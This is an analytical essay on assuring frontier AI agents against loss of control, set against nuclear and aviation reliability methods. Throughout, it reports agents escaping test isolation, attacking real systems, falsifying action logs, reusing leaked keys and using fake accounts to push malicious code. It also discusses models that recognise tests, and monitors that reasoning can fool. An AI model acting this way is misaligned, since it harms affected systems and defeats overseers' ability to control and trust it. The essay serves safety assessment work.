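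Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (getting a model to behave as its developer intends). It later withdrew its claims about what the models had believed, and now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. In reruns, Mythos 5 kept attacking even when researchers made it clearer that the target was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

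The company also tested whether its safeguards would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The security filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three, and the filter that reviews Claude's autonomous actions in its coding product would have blocked two. But a monitor that read the models' reasoning afterward would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to conclude that the target was simulated. The same faulty reasoning would have caused both the agent's training and the monitor to fail.

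This is a small sample, and Anthropic already knew what it was looking for, but it is some evidence for using different kinds of safeguard. The results for training are less encouraging. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation predicts real behaviour, but 30% is about 300 times the failure rate of one in 1,000 used in the calculation above.

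Anthropic has since improved its monitoring, secured its test environments and set requirements for outside partners. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that it has also moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security.

### Whether misconfigured tests count

Anthropic still believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. A defender of the barriers could go further and argue that we can learn nothing from these tests about a barrier built to nuclear standards, because the developers had switched safeguards off on purpose and, at Anthropic, someone had left a connection open by mistake.

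OpenAI has found evidence for this view. In early experiments, the instructions and software it uses in its products could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside its task. Its automatic reviewer would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs OpenAI checked.

The defender is right that a failure rate cannot be calculated from the incidents. Anthropic's first review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, but that figure excludes any runs in which isolation failed but the model broke into nothing. A better barrier might also fail far less often.

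But a nuclear designer could not set the incidents aside, because the demonstration has to cover every operating mode. If a barrier is not in its normal configuration, the designer must show that the remaining protection is adequate. For an AI developer, testing a model without its safeguards is a routine operating mode. It may also be one of the most dangerous, because the developer does not yet know what the model can do.

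The IAEA also expects mistakes like the open connection. It warns that human errors made before an accident can leave a barrier unable to work when it is needed, and asks for periodic tests and checks to find such errors. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet before the tests began would have helped.

Misconfiguration does not explain every case. OpenAI's agents got out through previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that the model did not escape its test environment and that the institute found no real-world harm. The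 isolation worked, but the model's training did not keep it within its instructions.

Part of OpenAI's hundredfold reduction depends on the model following instructions. If training has failed badly enough that a model ignores its instructions, the reduction may disappear when the developer most needs it. So a developer could not multiply the reduction by the reliability of the model's training as though the two were independent.

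### Random faults and deliberate action

Even if the barriers share no cause of failure, the three-barrier calculation assumes that failures are random, and an agent's actions are not. A building might have three walls, one inside another, each with 1,000 doors, one of which is unlocked. A gust of wind that pushes one random door in each wall would get through all three one time in a billion. A burglar who tries every door needs at most 3,000 attempts, because he can get through the walls one at a time.

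OpenAI argues that agents facing several independent controls have to get past all of them simultaneously. That is true only if somebody notices the first breach and closes it before the agents reach the next control. Otherwise the agents can get past the controls one at a time, and in July they had days to do so.

Unlike valves, agents can also learn from their failures and help other agents learn from them. METR found that some agents ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk in order to gather information for the others, and that together they achieved things none could have achieved alone. Later, agents running on a different model found keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain control of the package store.

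Adding a barrier can prompt new attempts to defeat it. The agents wrongly believed that the scoring system would check the record of their actions for cheating, so they looked for ways to falsify the record. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the records it examined. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors use. It may have kept a separate record, or the two reports may cover different runs. A developer would need to know which, because a monitor is not independent of an agent that can edit the logs the monitor reads.

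The FAA's method excludes sabotage and similar intentional acts, so it was not designed for opponents. The IAEA likewise publishes its security guidance in a separate series, although it wants designers to ensure that safety and security measures do not undermine each other.

Nuclear security uses a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers that a plant must be able to withstand. It might specify how many there are, what weapons and skills they have, and whether an employee is helping them. The plant's operator assumes that such an attack will happen and has to show that the defences would hold, so nobody has to estimate how often one will occur.

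This approach suits AI agents better. An agent resembles a dishonest employee more than an outside attacker, since it already has legitimate access. A developer could specify an agent with the abilities of its best model, many copies working together, several days to work and a good knowledge of the defences. The developer would assume that the agent attacks, so it would not have to estimate how often agents attack, which is the hardest number to measure in a fault tree for escape.

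However, a design basis threat gives no probability, so a developer cannot add this risk to the others and compare the total with an annual limit. It also makes no allowance for good training, so a developer whose models almost never attempt anything dangerous would have to build the same barriers as one whose models attempt it every week. That may be reasonable while nobody can measure the difference reliably, but it gives developers less reason to improve their training.

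A developer could combine the two approaches. It would show that any barrier an agent can influence holds against a deliberate attack, and use probabilities for faults unrelated to the agent, such as a power cut or a mistake in setting up a server. An agent could still exploit such a fault, so the developer would have to assume that the agent finds every lasting gap within its reach.

The hardest part would be choosing the threat to design against. Governments define theirs using intelligence about human groups, whose abilities usually change slowly. OpenAI designed its earlier network controls around its understanding of the threat at the time, in effect an informal design basis threat, and its agents exceeded it. A developer would have to revise its design basis threat before testing each new model, when it knows least about what the model can do.

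## Testing and operating experience as evidence

Whatever barriers a developer builds, it will also want to cite how many agents it has run, and for how many hours, without a loss of control. Both the nuclear and the aviation standards accept relevant experience as evidence. How much a clean record proves depends mainly on its length, and is simple to calculate if every hour is an independent trial.

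### How much a clean record proves

Suppose agents lose control at a constant average rate of λ times per agent-hour. The probability of getting through n hours without a failure is then e^(−λn), which is small if the rate is high and the record is long. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which so clean a record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 3/n

To bring this limit down to one in a billion, a developer needs about 3 billion failure-free hours. One agent would take 342,000 years to accumulate them, but 30,000 agents, the number on Anthropic's internal platform, would take about 11 years. For 99% confidence, the developer needs about 4.6 billion hours, which would take the same agents about 17 years.

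The eleven-year figure assumes a limit of one failure per billion agent-hours, which is lenient for a platform of that size because it permits a loss of control roughly every four years. If the limit is instead one in a million a year for the whole platform, the developer needs about 3 million years of failure-free operation. Adding agents doesn't shorten the wait, because doubling their number doubles the hours collected each year but also halves the failure rate allowed per hour. One year without a failure shows only that the platform loses control less than about three times a year, however many agents it runs.

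| Failure-free record, if every trial is independent | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|
| 3,000 tests of a shutdown control | 1 failure in 1,000 demands |
| 1 year of 30,000 agents | 1 in 88 million agent-hours, or 3 a year |
| 11 years of 30,000 agents | 1 in a billion agent-hours, or 1 every 4 years |
| 3 million years of 30,000 agents | 1 in a million years |

A developer can get stronger evidence by testing far more agents than it later releases. If 30,000 agents run for a year without failure and the developer then releases only 30, the upper limit on the chance of a failure among those 30 is about 3 in 1,000 a year, which is still 3,000 times too high.

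The first row of the table is more encouraging, because it takes only 3,000 successful tests to show that a barrier fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, and three such barriers could each be tested this way. But separate tests cannot show that the barriers fail independently, and showing that all three together fail no more than once in a billion demands would take 3 billion successful tests.

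### Why better testing does not close the gap

Aerospace engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. Two 1993 papers concluded that testing could not establish such low failure rates for complex software: *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, and *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, by Littlewood and Strigini.

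Butler and Finelli argue that software can be given a failure rate, even though it doesn't wear out and its faults are there from the start, because the inputs it receives from the outside world are unpredictable. It fails whenever one of those inputs triggers a fault.

They considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. On average, testers would wait 1.14 million years to see one copy fail, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running. (These figures don't match the 3/n calculation because the requirement is ten times stricter and they measure the average wait for a failure.)

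Testing would still take too long if testers fixed bugs as they found them and extrapolated the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first bug was fixed to 0.08% after the sixth. On that trend, the program would be reliable enough once programmers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

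Testers first find the faults that cause frequent failures. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a command and control system. By its 40th failure, the system had been tested for 22 times as long as it could then run, on average, before failing. By the 130th failure, the ratio had risen to 70. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

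Faster testing helps only with systems that receive few inputs. Butler and Finelli calculate that, if each test takes a tenth of a second, testing would take 1.3 years for a system that receives one input a day and 1.14 million years for one that receives ten inputs a second. An emergency shutdown control resembles the first system, while an agent that works all day resembles the second. Someone also has to judge whether each response was correct, which may take longer than the agent took to do the work.

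Metal is easier to test than software because its behaviour is continuous. A beam that holds ten tonnes will hold nine, so a test at a high load covers all the lower ones. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software tests don't extend to other cases in this way, because software fails on particular, non-obvious combinations of events rather than under too much of some identifiable stress. Engineers can therefore measure a reactor vessel's margin of safety, but usually not a program's.

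None of this rules out measuring software reliability at more ordinary levels. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practically in every case. The protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, is an example of engineers working with a modest figure. Salako and Zhao (2022) report in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that its software-based primary system had a target of one failure in 1,000 demands, and its hardwired secondary system had a target of one in 10,000. Testers can reach 99% confidence in the one-in-10,000 target with about 46,000 failure-free demands, if the tests are independent.

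### What prior evidence can add

A developer has some evidence about its system before testing begins. Bayesian methods let an assessor state their confidence in the system based on this evidence, then update it as results come in. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) lists several kinds of useful prior evidence, including successful operation elsewhere, detailed analysis of parts of the code, and the quality of the development process.

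Without other evidence, testing supports only short predictions. If an assessor starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, then after n failure-free hours they can give the system only a 50% chance of surviving the next n hours. To predict a billion safe hours with confidence, the assessor needs either many billions of hours of testing or good evidence from other sources. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining different kinds of evidence raises the level of reliability that engineers can demonstrate, but not to one failure in a billion hours. An assessor who is nearly certain of that figure before testing has assumed most of what the developer was supposed to show.

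An assessor could also choose convenient starting beliefs. Conservative Bayesian inference guards against this by requiring only the few beliefs that the assessor can justify, such as 75% confidence that the system fails no more than once in 100,000 demands. Many complete sets of beliefs are consistent with that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the system after the tests.

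Salako and Zhao used this method to examine tests that might not be independent. They found that if the assessor allows any chance that successes tend to cluster, a long run of successes can eventually *reduce* confidence in the system.

A simplified example with invented beliefs shows why. The assessor wants to know whether a system fails no more than once in 10,000 demands, and considers three possibilities:

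- 75%: it is reliable, and fails once in 100,000 demands.
- 20%: it is unreliable, and fails slightly more than once in 10,000 demands. The tests are independent.
- 5%: it is equally unreliable, but the tests are so alike that it will pass all of them or fail all of them.

In the third case, the system passes every test with a probability of 0.9999, whether there are ten tests or ten million. Confidence in the system then changes as follows:

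| Tests passed without a failure | Confidence that the system is reliable enough |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 10,000 | 85% |
| 50,000 | 90% |
| 200,000 | 67% |
| 1,000,000 | Less than 0.1% |

The first 50,000 successful tests nearly eliminate the second possibility, so confidence rises. Further successes are evidence against the reliable system too, because it should fail about ten times in a million tests. The best explanation for a perfect record over a million tests is that the tests cannot reveal the failures.

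The collapse comes partly from the method's pessimism, since the assessor in the example never considers that the system's failure rate might be below one in 100,000. A companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), shows that if the assessor has some reason to think the software contains no faults, confidence does not collapse but rises towards a ceiling as tests continue. With 70% initial confidence that there are no faults and a 5% suspicion that successes come together, the paper's formula gives a ceiling of about 93%.

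But Salako and Zhao think no one can expect self-driving software to be free of faults, because it relies on imperfect machine learning. The same presumably applies to frontier agents. A developer with a long clean record would therefore do better to check whether its tests can detect failures than to run more tests. Salako and Zhao also find that a few failures can sometimes leave an assessor more confident than none would, because a mixed record rules out the possibility that every test was bound to have the same result.

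### Whether many copies escape the limit

Butler and Finelli thought cost would rarely allow testing more than ten copies of a fault-tolerant system. An AI developer can run tens of thousands of copies, which is useful for measuring ordinary mistakes that vary from task to task, but much less useful for loss of control.

Copies of a model share its faults. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026), a review of how established reliability methods apply to AI, cites evidence that agents running on the same model often fail together. If 1,000 agent-hours on Anthropic's platform counted as only one independent trial, a year without failures would support a limit of one failure in 88,000 trials, not one in 88 million. Nobody knows how many agent-hours should count as one trial, and the number probably depends on the fault. For example, if a model would try to escape only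 when it found an unguarded way to copy its weights, a billion hours without such an opportunity would provide no evidence about what it would do with one.

Developers also lose at least some of this evidence with each new model. Pan and colleagues say that evidence expires when the model, its tools or the information it draws on changes. Even a small repair can be a problem. Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to the harm a bad fix can do, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the software for a long time afterwards. If a developer replaces its model after six months, 30,000 agents will have worked for about 131 million hours, less than a twentieth of the 3 billion needed.

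Ignoring the old model's record altogether would be too strict. Assessors can use conservative Bayesian methods to carry confidence over to a new system if they have evidence that it is no worse than the old one. A developer might well have such evidence for ordinary errors. But a more capable model could make fewer mistakes and still be more dangerous, because the abilities that make it better at its work could also help it escape.

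A third difficulty is that test conditions differ from real use. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that engineers could not use a program's reliability in one environment to predict its reliability in another. Language models can be sensitive to very small differences. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which minor changes to the form of harmful requests made leading models switch between refusing and complying 5% to 20% of the time.

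Developers can try to make up for this by concentrating their tests on the most dangerous conditions. Pan and colleagues recommend tests with corrupted memories, deliberate traps and tools the agent has no permission to use. Such tests find faults much faster than ordinary use. But developers can't turn the results into a failure rate without knowing how often each condition occurs in practice, and they may have no data on the rare ones.

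### Tests that the model recognises

Unlike valves and flight computers, an AI agent may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models can distinguish tests from real use. The researchers collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts of both kinds from 61 datasets and asked models to classify them. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a group of people. Both the models and the people did better on transcripts of agents at work than on chats.

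*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found that a model behaves differently when it believes it is being tested. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about rules against deception before acting, and its rate of covert misbehaviour fell from 13% to 0.4% across a wide range of tests. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be under test. When the researchers altered this reasoning, the model misbehaved less if it believed it was being tested and more if it did not. They could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests.

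These models were from 2025, and later ones are probably better at recognising tests. Models can also mistake real situations for tests, as when Anthropic's models treated real companies as part of an exercise. In both cases, the model's behaviour depended on whether it believed it was being tested, so a failure rate measured under one belief may not hold under the other.

Suppose a model recognises nine tests out of ten and always behaves well when it does. Only the remaining tenth provides any evidence, so the developer needs 30 billion hours instead of 3 billion. Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the model recognises tests at random. The tests for the most dangerous behaviour may be the easiest to recognise, since real users seldom leave a password to the model's weights where the model can find it. If the model recognises all of those tests, they are bound to succeed, like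 the tests run by Salako and Zhao's assessor.

Experience from real use partly avoids this problem, because there is no test for the model to recognise. But a model disposed to escape might also behave well in ordinary work until a rare opportunity arose.

### Counting precursors

A developer cannot measure the rate of loss of control by counting cases, because society might not recover from the first. It has to learn from precursors instead, such as the break-ins of 2026. The usual calculation is

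frequency of loss of control = frequency of precursor × probability that a precursor leads to loss of control

A developer's agents might break out of their test environments ten times in a year, with staff regaining control each time. At that rate, keeping the probability of a loss of control to one in a million a year would require that no more than one break-out in ten million end in one. Ten break-outs without a loss of control show, with 95% confidence, only that the probability per break-out is below about 26%. Showing that it is below one in ten million, at the same confidence, would take about 30 million such break-outs.

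Dividing the path to loss of control into steps makes better use of the data. Suppose agents attempt a forbidden action 1,000 times a year, one attempt in 100 gets past the access controls, and staff fail to notice one in 100 of those breaches within an hour. The developer can measure all these rates, and together they give one unnoticed breach every ten years. To reach one loss of control in a million years, the developer needs to reduce the rate by another factor of 100,000, and that reduction has to come from steps nobody has observed.

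The method also assumes that a loss of control would follow the same path as the precursors, and that a constant proportion of precursors become serious. Neither assumption is safe for AI agents. A careful agent may make a single attempt that works, without leaving the long record of failed attempts that a clumsy one would. If a developer trains its models not to make visible attempts, the number of precursors may fall either because the models are safer or because they hide their attempts better.

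Self-driving cars are a useful comparison because the companies that test them in California report both precursors and mileage. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 "disengagements", in which a car left autonomous mode, reported by four companies between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo had the most disengagements, with 224, but the lowest rate, at 0.083 per 1,000 miles. Zoox had 58, at about seven times Waymo's rate.

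The disengagements also came in clusters. Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent events would, and Pony AI's about three times as much. After allowing for this, the researchers could still detect improvements of 7% a month for Cruise and 14% for Pony AI, but they could not distinguish Waymo's apparent improvement of 2% a month from no change.

Even these figures provide little evidence about crashes. A car can do something dangerous without anyone taking over, and Pan and colleagues warn against pooling disengagements with collisions unless there is an explicit model of severity. Developers of AI agents would need a similar model to connect, say, an unauthorised login with a permanent loss of control, and no such loss has occurred to test it on.

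Precursors are much better at showing that a safety claim is wrong. The fault tree for escape assumed that agents would try to copy the model out 0.1 times a year. If the developer's monitors caught three attempts in one month, that assumed rate would almost certainly be too low, because the chance of seeing so many under it is about one in ten million. Precursors can also show which barriers fail most often and whether a repair has worked.

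To estimate failure rates from operating experience, a developer has to record how long its agents worked as well as what went wrong. Pan and colleagues recommend measuring exposure in task-hours or tool calls, and recording the model version, tools and permissions involved in each failure. Public registries of AI incidents rarely include this information, so researchers can use them to classify causes but not to estimate rates.

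### What statistical certification could certify

Levy and Perl are more optimistic about certifying AI systems with statistics. They propose that a regulator first set an acceptable probability of failure and define the range of inputs that the certificate will cover. The developer would then have to show, using two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA, that the system's probability of failure stays below that limit. Neither tool needs access to the model's internals.

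RoMA starts with one input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and makes many slightly altered copies. For each copy, it records how confident the system is in the most likely wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), or can be converted to one, RoMA uses the curve to calculate how often the system would give a wrong answer. It can therefore estimate the probability of failure even when no failure occurred in the sample. gRoMA repeats the process for many inputs, averages the results, and uses Hoeffding's inequality to calculate how far the average might be from the true value.

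Levy and Perl give a limit of one in a billion at 99% confidence as an example, and illustrate it with an automatic braking system. They certify no real system, and don't work out how many samples the developer would need. To keep the margin of error within one in a billion, Hoeffding's inequality requires

ln(100) ÷ (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples

Collecting that many samples would take about 73,000 years at a million a second. Hoeffding's inequality is very cautious, as Levy and Perl acknowledge, and simply counting independent tests without a failure would require only 4.6 billion tests. With a billion samples, the inequality gives a margin of error of about 5 in 100,000.

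RoMA's assumption that scores follow a bell curve is a weaker point. A probability of one in a billion lies about six standard deviations from the average, where there are almost no samples to show whether the curve still fits. Checks of RoMA so far have involved much more common failures. In one test on text with random typing errors, it estimated that a language model's answer would stay the same 94.44% of the time, and the true figure was 94.61%. That difference of 0.17 percentage points is very small for most purposes, but it is 1.7 million times one in a billion. Language models' scores also often fail the test for a normal distribution, in which case the method's formal guarantee doesn't apply.

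Even a valid certificate would cover something narrower than loss of control. RoMA measures whether random changes to an input lead to a wrong answer. Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attacks and any input outside the agreed range, and they require a new certificate whenever a developer materially updates the system. The method could probably certify that typing errors cause a filter for dangerous requests to fail no more than a few times in 100,000, but it could not certify what an agent would do with an opportunity that nobody had thought to include in the agreed range.

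Pan and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot yet estimate failure rates for agents in real use, because nobody has collected the necessary records. Most of the studies in their review used simulated tasks or faults that the researchers had created. If developers kept the records that the review recommends, they could measure common failures quite well. For a type of failure that never happened, even a year of perfect records would leave the upper limit on its rate at three a year for each platform. Pan and colleagues advise developers to require human confirmation for irreversible actions until field use has shown that their controls work.

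## Assuring the development process and arguing the safety case

Aircraft manufacturers cannot test complex flight software long enough to show that it fails less than once in a billion hours. Regulators look at how the manufacturer developed the software instead of requiring that much testing.

For a simple system with few functions, the FAA still lets manufacturers find design errors by exhaustive testing and direct inspection. It accepts that these methods may not work for complex or highly integrated systems, because it may be impossible to determine every state that the system and neighbouring systems could be in, or there may be too many tests to run. Manufacturers can then use development assurance, which must be more rigorous when a malfunction would have worse effects.

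The manufacturer must identify all requirements, including safety requirements that arise from interactions between systems. It must validate that the requirements are complete and correct, and separately verify that the design meets them. The Boeing 737 MAX shows why both checks matter. Its software followed the requirements by pushing the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. The sensor readings were wrong on two flights that crashed, killing 346 people.

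### How aviation grades software

For software, the FAA refers manufacturers to DO-178, a standard published by the industry body RTCA. The current version, DO-178C, assigns software to one of five levels according to the worst failure it could cause or contribute to.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 |
| C | Major | 62 |
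| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | None | 0 |

The levels also differ in how thoroughly engineers must test the code and how much of each engineer's work another person must check. If a level A program acts only when two conditions are both true, testers must show that each condition can change the result by itself.

Engineers must also be able to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and trace the code back to a requirement. If they find code that no requirement calls for, they have to remove it or justify keeping it.

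DO-178C does not attach a failure rate to any software level. A manufacturer that meets all 71 objectives has shown that it looked for errors as carefully as the industry knows how, but not that its software fails less than once in a billion hours. Regulators accept this evidence partly because software developed this way has a long service record.

### Why trained networks do not fit

Suppose an agent must never change its own permissions. In an ordinary program, an engineer could point to the lines of code that enforce this rule. A neural network's behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody can point to the ones that implement the rule. Engineers also can't go through the network and remove the parts that no requirement calls for.

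Coverage measurements don't help either. The program that runs a neural network is fairly short and does much the same arithmetic for every input, so a handful of tests could execute every line without revealing much about how the model behaves.

Frontier developers have something like written requirements. *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, an informal literature review that the blogger miclchen wrote with an AI model, describes two. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out objectives, rules and defaults, and OpenAI has published test prompts to go with it. Anthropic's constitution for Claude mostly explains the values the company wants the model to have, because rigid rules can work badly in situations nobody anticipated.

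An engineer can trace a requirement in the Model Spec to a test, but not to the part of the model that implements it. Anthropic's approach may produce better judgement in unfamiliar situations, but it makes verification harder, because it is easier to check whether a model obeyed a rule than whether it showed good judgement.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has tried to adapt development assurance to machine learning. Its 2024 concept paper proposes "learning assurance", which moves much of the scrutiny from code to data and training. The manufacturer defines the conditions in which the system will operate, shows that its data represent those conditions, controls the training process, and verifies that the trained model works on data not used in training.

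The paper covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. The model must finish learning before it enters service. Examples include a camera system that helps pilots land and a system that helps plan corrosion inspections. EASA initially excluded machine learning from components at the two highest assurance levels, which are generally those whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. In November 2025, EASA began consulting on formal specifications.

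A frontier agent has no comparably narrow set of operating conditions, and developers want it to work with little supervision. EASA's guidance therefore gives them no precedent for relying on a trained network to prevent a catastrophe. They need other evidence about what a model is disposed to do.

### Records of training

A developer can record what it trained a model on and what it rewarded. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assessed Claude Mythos Preview in April, covers its evaluation of training environments and its monitoring of training data. Anthropic also had a red team test its monitoring of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Three days after publication, Anthropic clarified that the red team had tested only one key component of that monitoring.

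These records are most useful for finding causes. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded models for probing systems outside their task. But a record of rewards does not show what the model learned from them. A model rewarded for passing a security check may have learned to write secure code, or only to write code that passes that check.

Training can also make developers' later tests less reliable. A model trained on examples that resemble an alignment test may pass it without being any safer in other situations. Anthropic's April document has a section on this risk. According to miclchen, the company also tries not to train models directly against the monitors it uses to assess safety, because doing so could teach the models to evade detection.

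Even a complete record is useful only if someone finds the relevant part. Anthropic's first search for break-ins used AI agents to go through the records and missed one of the four incidents. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff came across the missing records only while collecting material to share with METR. In the wider search that followed, Claude reviewed the 9.2 million records that a first scan had flagged, so a blind spot that Claude shared with the models under investigation could still have hidden an incident.

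### Alignment tests

Alignment tests put a model in a situation where it could misbehave and record what it does. In 2026 Lynch, Hughes and colleagues reported simulations in which frontier models covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened next. The mislabelling matters for assurance because developers use models to review other models' transcripts, and a reviewer that mislabels them could corrupt the evidence about the next model.

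Developers have also tested each other's models. In a 2025 exercise described by miclchen, Anthropic and OpenAI found no model from either company to be "egregiously misaligned", though all of them showed some worrying behaviour. OpenAI's o3 did better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on most measures. Another company's tests may catch problems that a developer's own tests miss, but they share the basic weakness that the model may recognise that it is being tested.

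This weakness can make even a good result hard to interpret. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. The institute and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested and that newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from greater awareness of being tested. Better training would support a safety claim, while greater awareness would make the test less reliable as evidence.

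Researchers have made some progress on realism. The institute built a test environment that models could not reliably tell apart from its own real coding work. When prompted, though, they could still distinguish the alignment tasks from ordinary ones. OpenAI generates new responses to old user conversations, with identifying details removed, and checks whether the rate of bad behaviour matches the rate after release. This is a good check for common problems, but ordinary conversations seldom give a model a chance to escape.

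Monitoring real work avoids artificial situations. In March 2026 OpenAI reported on five months of monitoring its internal coding agents. Across tens of millions of sessions, no real session had triggered the most serious kind of alert, which is meant to catch coherent scheming. OpenAI said it could not confidently estimate how much the monitor missed. Four months later, its agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test. The company had not yet extended its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning to that activity.

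Monitoring does find less serious problems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data and web access. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact. These cases are strong evidence that its models sometimes exceed their instructions, but finding none would have been much weaker evidence that the models never do.

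### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings. In principle, they could find a dangerous goal that the model had never acted on, which no behavioural test can do.

The best way to validate the methods is to plant a problem in a model and see whether investigators find it. In the 2025 paper *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Anthropic researchers and their collaborators trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. The team that failed could talk to the model but had no access to its internals or training data.

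That result is encouraging, but the successful teams also used the training data and ordinary questioning, so interpretability alone doesn't explain their success. The test also involved only one model with one planted objective, and the teams knew there was something to find. A goal that arose by accident might look quite different inside the network.

Researchers can also change a model's internal activity and observe how its behaviour changes. miclchen cites Anthropic's finding that suppressing a model's internal signs of test awareness can increase its rate of misaligned behaviour. Such experiments help developers judge how far to trust a good test result, but they do not establish the true rate of misbehaviour, because the suppression may be incomplete or may disturb something else.

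To support practical elimination, developers would have to use interpretability to show that a model has no dangerous goals, which requires far more coverage than finding one. Anthropic's researchers reported in 2025 that their method of tracing a model's reasoning gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A method with that coverage could find some dangerous goals but could not rule out others.

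### Outside audit

An auditor can check whether a developer has reported the other evidence honestly and interpreted it well. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. They think the top two levels are not yet feasible. Many of them work for organisations that assess AI systems and might gain from more auditing, but their low opinion of current audits is unlikely to help sell them.

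METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports, with varying access. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of its models automating research was very low because Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy to be informative, so this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

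METR had extensive access to private data when it reviewed the same part of the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought that the models might well have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold in July. Anthropic's staff had looked at much of the same information and reached a different view about the threshold.

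*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was a separate, much lighter review of that section of the August report, and relied only on the report itself. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

The terms have since improved. Six METR employees now get access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish and can redact only certain kinds of information. It withholds user data, legal material and details of its models' architecture.

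Redactions can still hide important evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk in its November study of automated research. The public has to trust METR's judgement of those findings. That is better than having to trust the developer, but a nuclear regulator would see all the evidence.

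Some security professionals doubt that the team is large enough. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He noted that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomed the arrangement as the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Both views can be right, because six people can find important errors without being able to show that none remain.

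Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when those assumptions stop being true. For a frontier model, that could happen within days.

| Evidence | What it can show about a model | How well researchers have validated it |
|---|---|---|
| Training records | What the developer rewarded | Partly: the red team tested one component of Anthropic's monitoring |
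| Alignment tests | That the model does something dangerous in a given situation | Well for some common behaviour, poorly for rare opportunities |
| Interpretability | That a particular goal or belief is probably present | On a few models with planted goals |
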